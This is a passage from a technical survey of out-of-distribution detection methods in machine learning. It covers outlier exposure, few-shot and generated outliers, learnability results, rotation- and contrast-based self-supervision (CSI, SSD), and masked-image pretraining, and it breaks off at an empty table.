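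Suppose the weights $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ both fit the data well. An outlier with features $(1, 1)$ lies on the boundary under the first weights, and one with features $(1, 2)$ lies on it under the second. A greedy rule that uses only the first weights always prefers $(1, 1)$, whereas drawing the weights at random gives both outliers a chance of being chosen. POEM should also skip many near-duplicates of familiar pictures, because their values would be close to −3.

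With the ImageNet pool, POEM's average miss rate was 2.54% for CIFAR-10 and 15.14% for CIFAR-100, compared with 4.62% and 19.25% for random outliers with the same energy-margin loss. Greedy selection, which used a different loss, gave 4.38% and 19.96%, slightly worse than random outliers for CIFAR-100. POEM took about twice as long to train as the random version.

Neither paper's averages include a near-OOD set, such as CIFAR-10 for a CIFAR-100 classifier, where hard outliers might help most. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave hard outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs but became slightly worse on others, such as noise. Mixing hard and random outliers is a reasonable precaution.

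### A few known outliers

Sometimes a user already has a few examples of the inputs that cause trouble. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested how much such examples help a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They trained a new last layer on the transformer's features, with outputs for the 100 known classes and the ten outlier classes from CIFAR-10. The familiarity score is the total probability assigned to the 100 known classes.

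When the outliers are one picture from each CIFAR-10 class, the training repeats each of the ten pictures 500 times to balance the classes. This gave an AUROC of 98.70% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.23% for a Mahalanobis score without outliers. Ten pictures per class gave 99.46%. The features matter a great deal, because the same transformer without the CIFAR-100 training reached only 88.73% with one picture per class.

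These figures show how well a detector recognises more examples of outlier classes it was trained on, but they are little evidence of how well it recognises new kinds. The same limitation applies to the paper's test with bacterial DNA, in which training on a small number of examples per OOD class raised AUROC from 76.73% to 88.48%. The OOD test classes were bacteria discovered after 2016, chosen to represent bacteria that were unknown when the classifier was built. If they really had been unknown, there would have been no examples of them to train on.

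Few-shot training is still useful for recurring problems, because once a person has identified an OOD input, the next version of the detector can learn from it. With CLIP, the names of the outlier classes can be enough. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the CIFAR-100 classes and got an AUROC of 69.49% on CIFAR-10. Adding the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised it to 94.68%.

### Rare skin conditions as outliers

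*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren et al., 2021) tested the harder case, in which the training and test outliers have different labels. Its dataset contained 14,427 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each became the known classes. The other 199 conditions were too rare to learn individually, so they served as outliers, with 68 for training, 66 for validation and 65 for testing.

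No condition or patient appeared in more than one of the three outlier groups. Guha Roy and colleagues also balanced the groups by skin type and by the medical risk of leaving the condition untreated. All the cases came from the same collection, so the network was less able to use differences in cameras or backgrounds as a cue.

They gave each of the 68 training conditions its own output, because a single "outlier" class would have had to cover very different diseases. The loss has two parts:

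$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y - \lambda \log p_{\text{group}}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct condition, and $p_{\text{group}}$ is the total probability of its group, either the 26 known conditions or the 68 outlier conditions. If the network gives the correct rare condition a probability of 0.1 and the other outlier conditions 0.6 in total, the first term is 2.30 but the second is only $0.36\lambda$. The second term trains the network to give outliers a high total probability even when it gives the correct condition a low one. A new rare condition may get a low probability on each of the 68 outlier outputs but a high total, and this total is the detection score.

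All the networks in the table started from one that had trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, maximum softmax | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier Exposure, maximum softmax | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One extra class | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| One class per rare condition | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| One class per rare condition, group loss with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 79.4% | 74.0% |

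Outlier Exposure barely helped, though it produced large gains on most CIFAR tests. Most of the improvement came from giving each rare condition its own class. The group loss added 1.1 points, about as much as results varied between runs, and a weight of $\lambda = 1$ reduced AUROC to 71.3% and accuracy to 50.5%. Even the best version in the table ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order. Guha Roy and colleagues point out that the test may underestimate performance in a clinic, where the network would have trained on some of the rare conditions.

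### Unlabelled deployment data

A classifier in use collects inputs from exactly the source that matters, but nobody has marked which are OOD. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of them are. If training treats the whole stream as outliers and gives it the same total weight as the familiar training set, the ideal probability that an input $x$ comes from the familiar set is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

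where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of familiar and OOD inputs. Dividing through by $p_{\text{in}}$ shows that the score depends only on the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ and falls as that ratio rises. The ranking is therefore the same as with a clean set of the same outliers.

However, the scores lie much closer together. With $\pi = 0.1$, an input that never occurs among the OOD inputs scores 0.53, compared with 1.00 when the outliers are clean. An input that is equally dense among both kinds scores 0.50 whether or not the outliers are clean. With a finite sample, estimation error can easily hide a gap of 0.03. The mislabelled familiar inputs can also harm the classifier if the loss pushes its predictions on them towards equal probabilities for all classes.

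Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, list several methods that use unlabelled deployment data. Some are based on positive-unlabelled learning, which trains on one labelled group and an unlabelled mixture. They object that such data must be plentiful and representative of later OOD inputs. For example, data collected in summer may contain none of the problems that arise in winter. The final test should therefore use inputs from a later period than the training data.

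### Generated outliers

Generating outliers avoids having to collect them, but the results depend heavily on the generator. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an earlier method by Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), which trains the classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces pictures near the classifier's decision boundary. For CIFAR-10, the GAN raised average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, but the false-flag rate when 95% of outliers are caught also rose, from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with real outliers gave an AUROC of 97.2% and a false-flag rate of 11.8%.

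Newer generators can make more realistic outliers. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Kwon and colleagues that erases the known object from a training picture and fills the gap with a diffusion model. The background stays the same, so these outliers should contain fewer unintended cues than pictures from another source.

For text, Abbas and colleagues generated outliers with Llama 3 70B Instruct. To make near outliers, they put familiar examples in the prompt and asked for text from the same domain but a different class. For far outliers, they first had the model write a few examples from another domain, then used those to guide the rest. After removing invalid or repetitive texts and those of unsuitable length, they trained a smaller language model, Llama-2 13B, to sort inputs into two known classes and an OOD class.

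The familiar texts were either online comments from Civil Comments, labelled toxic or harmless, or exchanges from BeaverTails, labelled harmful or safe. The table gives the share of outliers the detector missed when set to keep 95% of familiar texts.

| Familiar text | OOD text | Energy, no outliers | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | GSM8K (maths problems) | 96.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
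| Civil Comments | SST-2 (film reviews) | 70.35% | 10.16% | 0.06% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen (statements about social groups) | 84.89% | 12.66% | 4.79% |
| BeaverTails | GSM8K (maths problems) | 47.38% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 92.50% | 55.78% | 22.00% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 92.94% | 66.38% | 50.56% |

Generated outliers matched real ones on the maths problems, which are far OOD, but were clearly worse on the other four sets, all near OOD. On BeaverTails with sexual content, drugs and weapons as the OOD text, training on outliers also lowered accuracy on the known classes, from 83.54% to 68.91% with generated outliers and 73.52% with real ones.

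The "real outliers" column is an ideal case, because the training outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers. The generated outliers may have a similar advantage. Accuracy on familiar text differs between OOD sets, which suggests that Abbas and colleagues trained a separate detector for each set. If they also wrote the prompts with each set's kind of text in mind, the results show that a language model can imitate a known kind of outlier, but not that training on its outliers helps a detector recognize unknown kinds.

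### What familiar inputs alone can't determine

Every choice of outliers is an assumption about which OOD inputs will arrive. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used PAC (probably approximately correct) learning theory to examine whether a detector can learn when test inputs may come from classes unknown during training. In this theory, a problem is learnable if a learner's error approaches the best achievable error as its training set grows. They found a condition that must hold for OOD detection to be learnable. In the journal follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) used this condition to prove that learning is impossible in several scenarios.

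A toy example in which all familiar inputs look identical shows how such an impossibility can arise. In one world, half of the test inputs are OOD and look different, so the best detector accepts the familiar-looking inputs and makes no errors. In another world, nine in ten test inputs are OOD and look exactly like the familiar ones, so the best detector rejects everything and is wrong 10% of the time. A detector that accepts familiar-looking inputs is wrong 90% of the time in the second world, and one that rejects them is wrong half the time in the first. The familiar training data is the same in both worlds, so more of it can't show which rule to use.

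The theorems don't rule out useful detectors. Fang, Li and Liu note that some of their conditions may not hold in practice, and the overlap in the toy example is extreme. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one training-set size must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the size needed may depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement.

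A detector can accept inputs within some distance of a training example and shrink that distance as the training set grows. However small a fixed distance we choose, the detector eventually rejects all OOD inputs that far from the familiar ones. But at every training-set size, other OOD inputs could be close enough to be accepted. Training on auxiliary outliers can help by indicating where some of those close inputs lie, provided the outliers are outside the known classes.

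### Removing overlap

If the training outliers include pictures of the known classes, training lowers the classifier's confidence on pictures it should recognise. Overlap with the test outliers makes the detector look better at handling new inputs than it is. Removing duplicates solves only part of the problem, because 80 Million Tiny Images can still contain other pictures of trucks after the CIFAR pictures are removed. Chen and colleagues skipped the hardest part of the dataset for this reason.

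Since the withdrawal of that collection, new projects need another pool, such as its cleaned subset or a version of ImageNet. Changing the pool means checking for overlap again, since ImageNet has many dog breeds and CIFAR-10 has a dog class. A careful procedure would be:

1. Choose the known classes and the test outliers before looking at the pool.
2. Remove exact copies of any training or test picture by comparing file hashes, after converting all pictures to the same size and format.
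3. Find near-duplicates by comparing features from a pretrained network, and inspect the closest pairs by eye.
4. Remove every label that matches a known class, including synonyms and subtypes. For "dog", this includes all the breeds.
5. If the pool has no labels, run a classifier trained without outliers over it, and inspect the pictures that it assigns to each class with the highest confidence.
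6. Remove the classes of the test outliers as well as the pictures themselves, if the test is meant to measure detection of new classes.
7. Split the remaining outliers into training and validation sets by class and source, and in medical data also by patient.
8. Inspect a random sample of what is left, and report how much overlap remains.

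## Self-supervised training with rotations and contrasting views

Training on outliers covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that someone thought to collect. Self-supervised training instead gives the network an extra task on familiar inputs that needs no human labels. For example, a program can rotate a photograph by 90 degrees and train the network to predict the angle. To predict a horse's orientation, the network needs information about its legs, back and head as well as its colour. The network will often do worse at this task on objects missing from its training data, or produce unusual features for them, and a detector can use either sign.

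### Naming the rotation

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a second output layer, the rotation head. It receives the same last features as the class output and returns a probability for each of four angles: 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If $R_r(x)$ is the picture $x$ turned by the angle $r$, the loss for a picture of class $y$ is

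$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) - \sum_{r} \log p_{\text{rot}}\big(r \mid R_r(x)\big)$$

The class term uses only the upright picture, while the rotation term uses all four copies. Both terms change the layers that the two outputs share, so the classifier's features also have to carry information about shape and position. After training, the score is

$$U_{\text{rotation}}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \log p_{\text{rot}}\big(r \mid R_r(x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big[u \,\|\, p(x)\big]$$

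Here a high score means an unfamiliar picture. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the class probabilities are from an even split $u$, so it grows with the classifier's confidence. The paper prints a plus sign in front of this term, which is probably a mistake, because a confident classification would then raise the score.

Suppose the network gives the correct angle these probabilities for a dog, which is a known class, and a seashell, which is not:

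| Picture | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Seashell | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

Guessing would give the correct rotation a probability of 0.25 each time, for an average loss of 1.39. If both pictures get the same class probabilities, the maximum-softmax baseline can't separate them, but the rotation term still puts the seashell 0.87 higher.

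The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a network gives the correct rotation of one picture probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.01 at the four angles, the average loss is 1.19. A second picture with 0.715 at every angle has an average loss of only 0.34, although its probabilities have the same sum. An older score for networks trained on rotation alone adds the probabilities, so the two pictures would score as equally familiar.

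The table compares the full score with the maximum-softmax baseline on the five OOD sets of real pictures. The false-flag rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs.

| OOD set | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, rotation | False flags, baseline | False flags, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| SVHN | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 88.5% | 93.2% | 39.5% | 28.7% |
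| Places365 (scenes) | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |

The large gain on textures makes sense, because a patch of gravel or cloth often has no right way up, so the rotation head can do no better than chance. Most CIFAR-100 photographs do have a right way up, and it is often predictable from the training classes. A fox stands on its legs as a dog does, so a network can often predict the rotation without having trained on foxes, and the false-flag rate on CIFAR-100 hardly moved.

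Hendrycks and colleagues also trained detectors on a single CIFAR-10 class and used the other nine as OOD inputs. Their self-supervised network was trained to predict how an image had been rotated and shifted vertically or horizontally. Its average AUROC was 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a network trained to separate the class from auxiliary outliers. Combining the two kinds of training raised the average to 95.6%. Aeroplanes were the clearest exception to the self-supervised network's advantage. It scored 77.5% on them, while the network trained on outliers scored 87.6%, perhaps because an aeroplane against plain sky gives few clues to how the image was rotated.

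### CSI: rotated copies as different objects

CSI, short for contrasting shifted instances, comes from Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in the paper *CSI*. It builds on SimCLR, a contrastive method, which means that the network learns by comparing pictures with one another. SimCLR makes two views of each picture by random cropping, mirroring and colour changes. It trains the network to give those two views similar features, and to give views of other pictures different ones. CSI adds rotated copies and treats each of them as another object. For a view $a$ whose partner is $b$, the loss is

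$$\ell(a, b) = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_a, z_b)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq a} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_a, z_k)/\tau}}$$

where $z$ is the output feature vector, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.5. A batch holds 128 pictures at four angles, which makes 512 "objects" and 1,024 views. Each view has one partner and 1,022 views to move away from, including six that show the same picture at other angles.

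In a small example batch, a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, 0.8 to a rotated copy and 0 to another picture, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training lowers the similarity to the rotated copy to 0, the loss falls to 0.29. To do this, the network must represent whatever distinguishes an upright horse from one lying on its side. CSI adds the previous method's rotation-prediction loss, with equal weight.

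The score combines what the network learned from both losses:

$$S_{\text{CSI}}(x) = \sum_r \Big[\alpha_r \max_m \mathrm{sim}\big(z(R_r x_m),\, z(R_r x)\big)\,\lVert z(R_r x)\rVert + \beta_r\, w_r(R_r x)\Big]$$

For each angle $r$, the detector finds the training picture $x_m$ most similar to the input at the same angle and multiplies the similarity by the length of the input's feature vector. It then adds $w_r$, the pre-softmax rotation output for the correct angle. It scales the two parts with the constants $\alpha_r$ and $\beta_r$, which divide each part by its average over the training pictures. With a similarity of 0.9, a feature vector of length 10 contributes 9 before this scaling, and one of length 4 contributes 3.6.

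It is less obvious why a feature vector's length should indicate familiarity, because cosine similarity ignores length. One possible reason is that the gradient of a loss based on cosine similarity is perpendicular to the feature vector, so a step along it lengthens the vector slightly. Training would then lengthen the feature vectors of familiar pictures as a side effect. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score removes length by normalising the vectors, whereas CSI keeps it as a separate factor.

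CSI reached an average AUROC of 94.3% on the single-class CIFAR-10 test, compared with 87.9% for plain SimCLR. Contrasting the rotated copies without predicting the angle gave 91.6%, and predicting the angle without contrasting the copies gave 88.6%. Some pairs of classes remained hard to separate. The network trained on cats had an AUROC of only 67.0% with dogs as the outliers. Training on trucks gave 72.3% with cars as the outliers, although training on cars gave 95.0% with trucks as the outliers.

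When Tack and colleagues trained on all ten classes without labels, CSI had an AUROC of 89.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.3% for naming rotations and shifts. They also found that two popular OOD sets, shrunken versions of LSUN and ImageNet, contained artefacts from faulty resizing. On a corrected LSUN set, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3%, and rotation naming's fell from 89.2% to 77.7%. Much of the earlier success on these sets may therefore have come from the artefacts.

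A version that uses labels treats every combination of class and angle as a separate class, which gives 40 classes for CIFAR-10. It also adds an ordinary class output and uses the maximum softmax probability as the score. AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 90.5%, compared with 85.8% for a conventionally trained classifier, and class accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.8%. Averaging the predictions over four rotated copies raised AUROC to 92.2% and accuracy to 96.1%.

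CSI's sum of twelve numbers, three for each angle, is a rule of thumb. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, replace it with a statistical test. They convert each number into a z-value, which follows a standard normal distribution for familiar pictures, and combine the twelve in a way that counts low values more heavily than high ones. For a constant $\epsilon > 0$, each z-value contributes

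- $-\tfrac{1}{2}z^2$ if $z \le -\epsilon$;
- $\epsilon z + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2$ otherwise.

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, z-values of −3 and 3 contribute −4.5 and about 1.6, so a number that strongly suggests a familiar input can't cancel one that strongly suggests an unfamiliar input, as it would in a plain average. Reehorst and Schniter report better results than CSI both with and without labels. Their derivation assumes the twelve numbers are independent, which they don't expect to hold in practice.

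### SSD: contrastive features and one distance

SSD, by Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), drops the rotated copies and trains a ResNet-50 with the plain SimCLR loss. It scales the features from the last block to length one and scores each input by its Mahalanobis distance from the training features. The method allows several clusters, but a single cluster worked best with these features, so the detector needs only one mean and one covariance matrix.

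Sehwag and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 and found that the directions in which the training features varied most were the least useful for telling the two datasets apart. This supports using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives those directions less weight.

Trained without labels, SSD had an AUROC of 90.6% on CIFAR-100 and 99.6% on house numbers, the same as a conventionally trained network using the same distance. When both were trained on CIFAR-100, SSD did better on CIFAR-10 (69.6% against 55.3%) but worse on textures (82.9% against 98.8%). On ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult pictures from outside the usual ImageNet classes, an ImageNet version of SSD scored 45.2%, which is worse than chance, while the conventional network scored 75.5%.

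The few-shot version also measures the distance to a small group of known outliers:

$$U_{\text{few-shot}}(x) = d^2_{\text{in}}(x) - d^2_{\text{out}}(x)$$

A picture with a squared distance of 30 from the familiar features and 10 from the outliers scores 30 − 10 = 20, so the detector treats it as more unfamiliar than one with distances of 30 and 40, which scores −10. The outliers' covariance is hard to estimate from so few examples, so Sehwag and colleagues use about ten altered copies of each outlier and a shrinkage estimate like the one in MM++. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and five pictures from each CIFAR-10 class as outliers, shrinkage raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 69.6% to 77.1%, and adding the altered copies raised it to 78.3%.

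Shots are counted per class, so five-shot detection of CIFAR-100 pictures uses 500 outliers. These outliers come from the same classes as the test outliers, so these figures have the same limitation as the few-shot results of Fort and colleagues.

SSD+ uses class labels to treat all images of the same class as positive pairs in the contrastive loss. Sehwag and colleagues report an average AUROC of 92.4% over four pairs of CIFAR and OOD sets, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier method. But for CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the average includes the 78.3% from a softmax classifier trained on the features. The Mahalanobis distance gave 72.1% on this pair, and using that score instead would lower the average to 90.9%, below the best earlier method.

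### Reject classes with invented labels

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use auxiliary outliers, as Outlier Exposure does, but spread them over several extra classes. The dermatology classifier of Guha Roy and colleagues had a real diagnosis for each outlier. Here the outliers have no labels, so the network's own predictions supply them:

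1. Train the classifier on labelled familiar pictures in the usual way.
2. Continue with batches that also contain five times as many outliers.
3. If an outlier's most probable output is a reject class, use that class as its label.
4. If it is a known class, pick a reject class at random as the label.
5. Add the cross-entropy on the familiar pictures to five times the cross-entropy on the outliers, and update the network.

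The score is the total probability of the reject classes. If an outlier gets 0.30 for cat, 0.05 for the other known classes together and 0.13 for each of five reject classes, its score is 0.65, which is strong evidence of an outlier. But cat is the most probable single class, so training still gives the picture a random label.

The method is self-supervised only in how it divides the outliers among the reject classes, since someone still has to supply inputs labelled as outliers. If the network learned the task perfectly, the total reject probability would rank inputs in the same order as the probability of a single extra class, so any advantage over using a single class must come from how the network learns and generalises.

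Mohseni and colleagues used five reject classes for CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100, with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Average AUROC over five OOD sets was 97.7% for CIFAR-10 and 88.2% for CIFAR-100, compared with 95.9% and 81.4% for Outlier Exposure. The gain again came from inputs far from the training data. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose from 82.86% to 95.82% on house numbers but only from 77.53% to 77.70% on CIFAR-10. When set to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 pictures, the CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly flagged 30.07% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 26.59% for Outlier Exposure.

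Their ablation gives little evidence that the invented labels helped. For CIFAR-10, they tried 14 different numbers of reject classes, from 1 to 50, and the standard deviation of AUROC was only 0.31 points. The source of the outliers mattered far more. Replacing 80 Million Tiny Images with shrunken ImageNet pictures lowered average AUROC from 97.37% to 90.40% for CIFAR-10 and from 88.24% to 84.99% for CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues saw the reverse when they made a similar change for CIFAR-100 with a different training method, so neither pool is better in general.

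A later method, *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), also sorts unlabelled pictures during training. It discards those it can't assign confidently and retrains on the rest. This should reduce the harm from wrong labels, though it may also remove the borderline pictures that are most useful for training.

### One network or two, and how many copies

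Some of these detectors share the classifier's network, while others need a second one. The table lists what each method requires and how many times a picture must pass through a network.

| Method | Class labels | Auxiliary outliers | Second network | Passes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation head | yes | no | no | 4 |
| CSI, unlabelled | no | no | yes | 4 to 40, plus 1 for the classifier |
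| CSI, labelled | yes | no | no | 1 or 4 |
| SSD | no | only in the few-shot version | yes | 1, plus 1 for the classifier |
| SSD+ with a class output | yes | only in the few-shot version | no | 1 |
| Reject classes | yes | yes | no | 1 |

A second network leaves the classifier unchanged and can learn from unlabelled pictures. When Sehwag and colleagues added 10,000 unlabelled pictures to the 5,000 training pictures of STL10, SSD's AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 94.7% to 99.4%. But a second network measures how unfamiliar a picture is to that network, not to the classifier, so it may reject a picture that the classifier handles well or accept one that the classifier gets wrong.

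CSI makes 40 passes because it scores ten copies of a picture, each with a random crop and colour change, at each of the four angles. In the single-class CIFAR-10 test, AUROC was 94.13% with 40 copies and 92.22% with four, so ten times the computation added about two points. Processing the copies in parallel on a graphics processor limits the delay but not the total computation. The search for the nearest training picture is easier to shorten. Replacing the training features with cluster centres, one for every hundred pictures, lowered AUROC only from 94.31% to 94.22%.

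### What the transformation assumes

If a picture looks equally plausible at every angle, the best possible prediction is 25% for each, and the rotation loss is 1.39 for familiar and unfamiliar pictures alike. This is likely when a classifier sorts balls, coins without visible markings, fabrics or gravel. Many microscope images also have no natural top, since a cell can lie on the slide at any angle, and neither do satellite images of fields or forest. A network may still learn to predict the angle from a scale bar, or from shadows that fall the same way because the satellite always passes at the same hour, without learning much about the cells or the forest.

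Rotation can also fail when the familiar objects do have a right way up. A detector trained to treat an upside-down bottle as a different object may flag it on a conveyor belt, where bottles arrive at any angle. Training a network to treat different views as the same object can instead make the detector miss novel objects. SimCLR's colour changes teach the network to ignore colour, so the detector may miss an unripe tomato among ripe ones.

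Tack and colleagues compared both choices on the single-class CIFAR-10 test. They first measured how easily a plain SimCLR network told original pictures from transformed ones. Then they trained new networks that treated the transformed copy as either the same object or a different one. The plain SimCLR baseline had an AUROC of 87.9%.

| Transformation | Original against transformed | Treated as the same object | Treated as a different object |
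|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled pieces | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Missing patch | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

The same transformation can thus help or harm. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar pattern in accuracy on corrupted pictures. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.7% when the classifier trained on rotated copies with unchanged class labels, but rose to 76.9% when it had to name the rotation.

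The first column of the table suggests that one can choose a transformation without OOD data by picking the one whose results the plain network most easily distinguishes from the originals. This works for the two strongest candidates but doesn't correctly order the rest, since noise beats the missing patch. On photographs of textures, with textiles as the OOD set, the check ranked noise above rotation. Treating noisy copies as different objects improved detection over plain SimCLR, whereas using rotated copies made it worse.

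The most effective transformation can differ even between two sets of everyday photographs. Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared seven transformations and found that rotation was the most effective for CIFAR-10 and for 30 ImageNet classes. It was among the least effective for CIFAR-100, where sharpening and colour changes did better. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, a CIFAR-100 network trained only to predict rotations had an AUROC of 50.1% on CIFAR-10, about the level of chance.

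The 2021 method therefore uses the loss on held-out familiar pictures to choose a set of transformations, and then their weights. For CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 84.35%, against 79.98% for CSI. But on textures it scored slightly below CSI (77.99% against 78.31%), so low loss on familiar pictures doesn't guarantee good detection of every kind of OOD input.

In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) proved that no self-supervised task works for all possible classes. For example, in pictures of coloured shapes where colour and shape are independent, predicting the rotation requires only the shape, so a network that keeps only what the task requires discards the colour. If the familiar classes are "red" and "blue", a green triangle gets the same features as a red one, and no score computed from those features can separate them, a failure the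 researchers call label blindness. Training only on red and blue pictures doesn't help, because selecting them by colour gives the network no information about shape.

The theorem assumes exact independence and features with no surplus information. Real networks usually keep some surplus, and the classes in most photographs depend partly on shape. Yang and colleagues argue that detection is still unreliable when the task and the classes are only weakly related. They trained a SimCLR network on faces and tried to detect unfamiliar facial expressions, but the features depended little on the eyebrows and mouth, and detection failed. Methods that also train on class labels are less prone to this failure because the class loss preserves the features that separate the known classes, though a new class may differ from them in some other way.

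To test for label blindness, Yang and colleagues randomly divide the classes of one dataset into familiar and OOD groups, so both groups share a source and a style. Existing detectors trained without labels failed this test under the conditions the theory describes. Self-supervised detectors did well on the single-class CIFAR-10 tests, which also draw both groups from one dataset. This fits the theory if telling animals and vehicles apart depends on the same shapes as recognizing a rotation. Holding out a few known classes, then, tests a self-supervised network for label blindness and can also expose unintended cues in outlier training.

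## Masked-image pretraining and the second method called MOOD

Most of the self-supervised detectors above learn only from the kind of images the classifier is meant to recognize. Masked-image MOOD, by Li and colleagues, first trains on a much larger collection of images.

### From hidden patches to a distance

The full procedure has four stages:

1. Pretrain a vision transformer to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures from ImageNet-21k, without using their labels.
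2. Continue training it to predict the ImageNet-21k labels, which cover roughly 21,000 classes.
3. Fine-tune it on the in-distribution classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10.
4. Score each input by the Mahalanobis distance of its features from the training features.

In the reconstruction stage, the transformer receives each picture as a 14-by-14 grid of patches, with some of the 196 patches hidden. It doesn't predict the missing pixels directly. A separate network has already assigned each patch a code from a fixed vocabulary, and the transformer has to name the codes of the hidden patches. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x^M$ the picture with the gaps and $t_i$ the code of patch $i$, the loss is

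$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(t_i \mid x^M)$$

Suppose a hidden patch covers a horse's knee. If the network gives the right code a probability of 0.05, the patch adds 3.0 to the loss. If it learns to use the visible hoof and thigh, raising the probability to 0.4, the patch adds only 0.9.

### Whether reconstruction avoids shortcuts

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier learns only the patterns that separate its classes. *MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs by the cats' pointed ears. A fox also has pointed ears, so the network classifies it as a cat. A network that has to fill in hidden ears must learn how ears fit with the rest of the animal. Li and colleagues count contrastive learning as a kind of classification because it sorts pictures by labels created during training.

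The evidence for these shortcuts comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training pictures so that the trained classifier misclassifies other pictures containing it. This shows that a classifier will use a planted pattern when it helps, but not that its ordinary features are too poor to detect a new class. Reconstruction has shortcuts too, since a network can often predict a hidden patch of sky from the sky around it. The reconstruction loss is itself a cross-entropy over codes, and pretraining is followed by two stages of ordinary classification, which could bring the classification shortcuts back.

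Li and colleagues compared three kinds of pretraining. The table gives the average AUROC over several OOD sets. ImageNet-30 is a set of 30 ImageNet classes, and MoCo v3 is a contrastive method.

| In-distribution set | Reconstruction | Classification | Contrastive (MoCo v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.0% | 86.7% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet-30 | 98.9% | 98.8% | 86.0% |

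Reconstruction is ten points ahead of classification on CIFAR-100 but level with it on ImageNet-30. Classification did better on food photographs (98.3% against 96.6%), which the paper counts among the hard cases for ImageNet-30. This result doesn't fit the idea that shortcuts are the main problem, because reconstruction should then help most with OOD pictures that resemble the known classes.

The gap on CIFAR-100 also depends on a weak baseline. The classification-pretrained network reached 78.0% on house numbers and 93.5% on CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues had already reported 97.80% and 96.23% using the same kind of distance and a transformer that also learned from ImageNet-21k labels. Their average over the two sets is 97.0%, compared with 97.4% for masked-image MOOD, so little of the ten-point advantage remains against this stronger baseline. The comparison isn't exact, because masked-image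 MOOD used a ViT-Large, while Fort and colleagues combined a ResNet-50 with the smaller ViT-B.

### How much the labels contribute

In an ablation, Li and colleagues removed one or both of the labelled stages from the pipeline. The averages below are calculated from the paper's individual results, with the printed average in brackets where it differs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
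|---|---|---|---|
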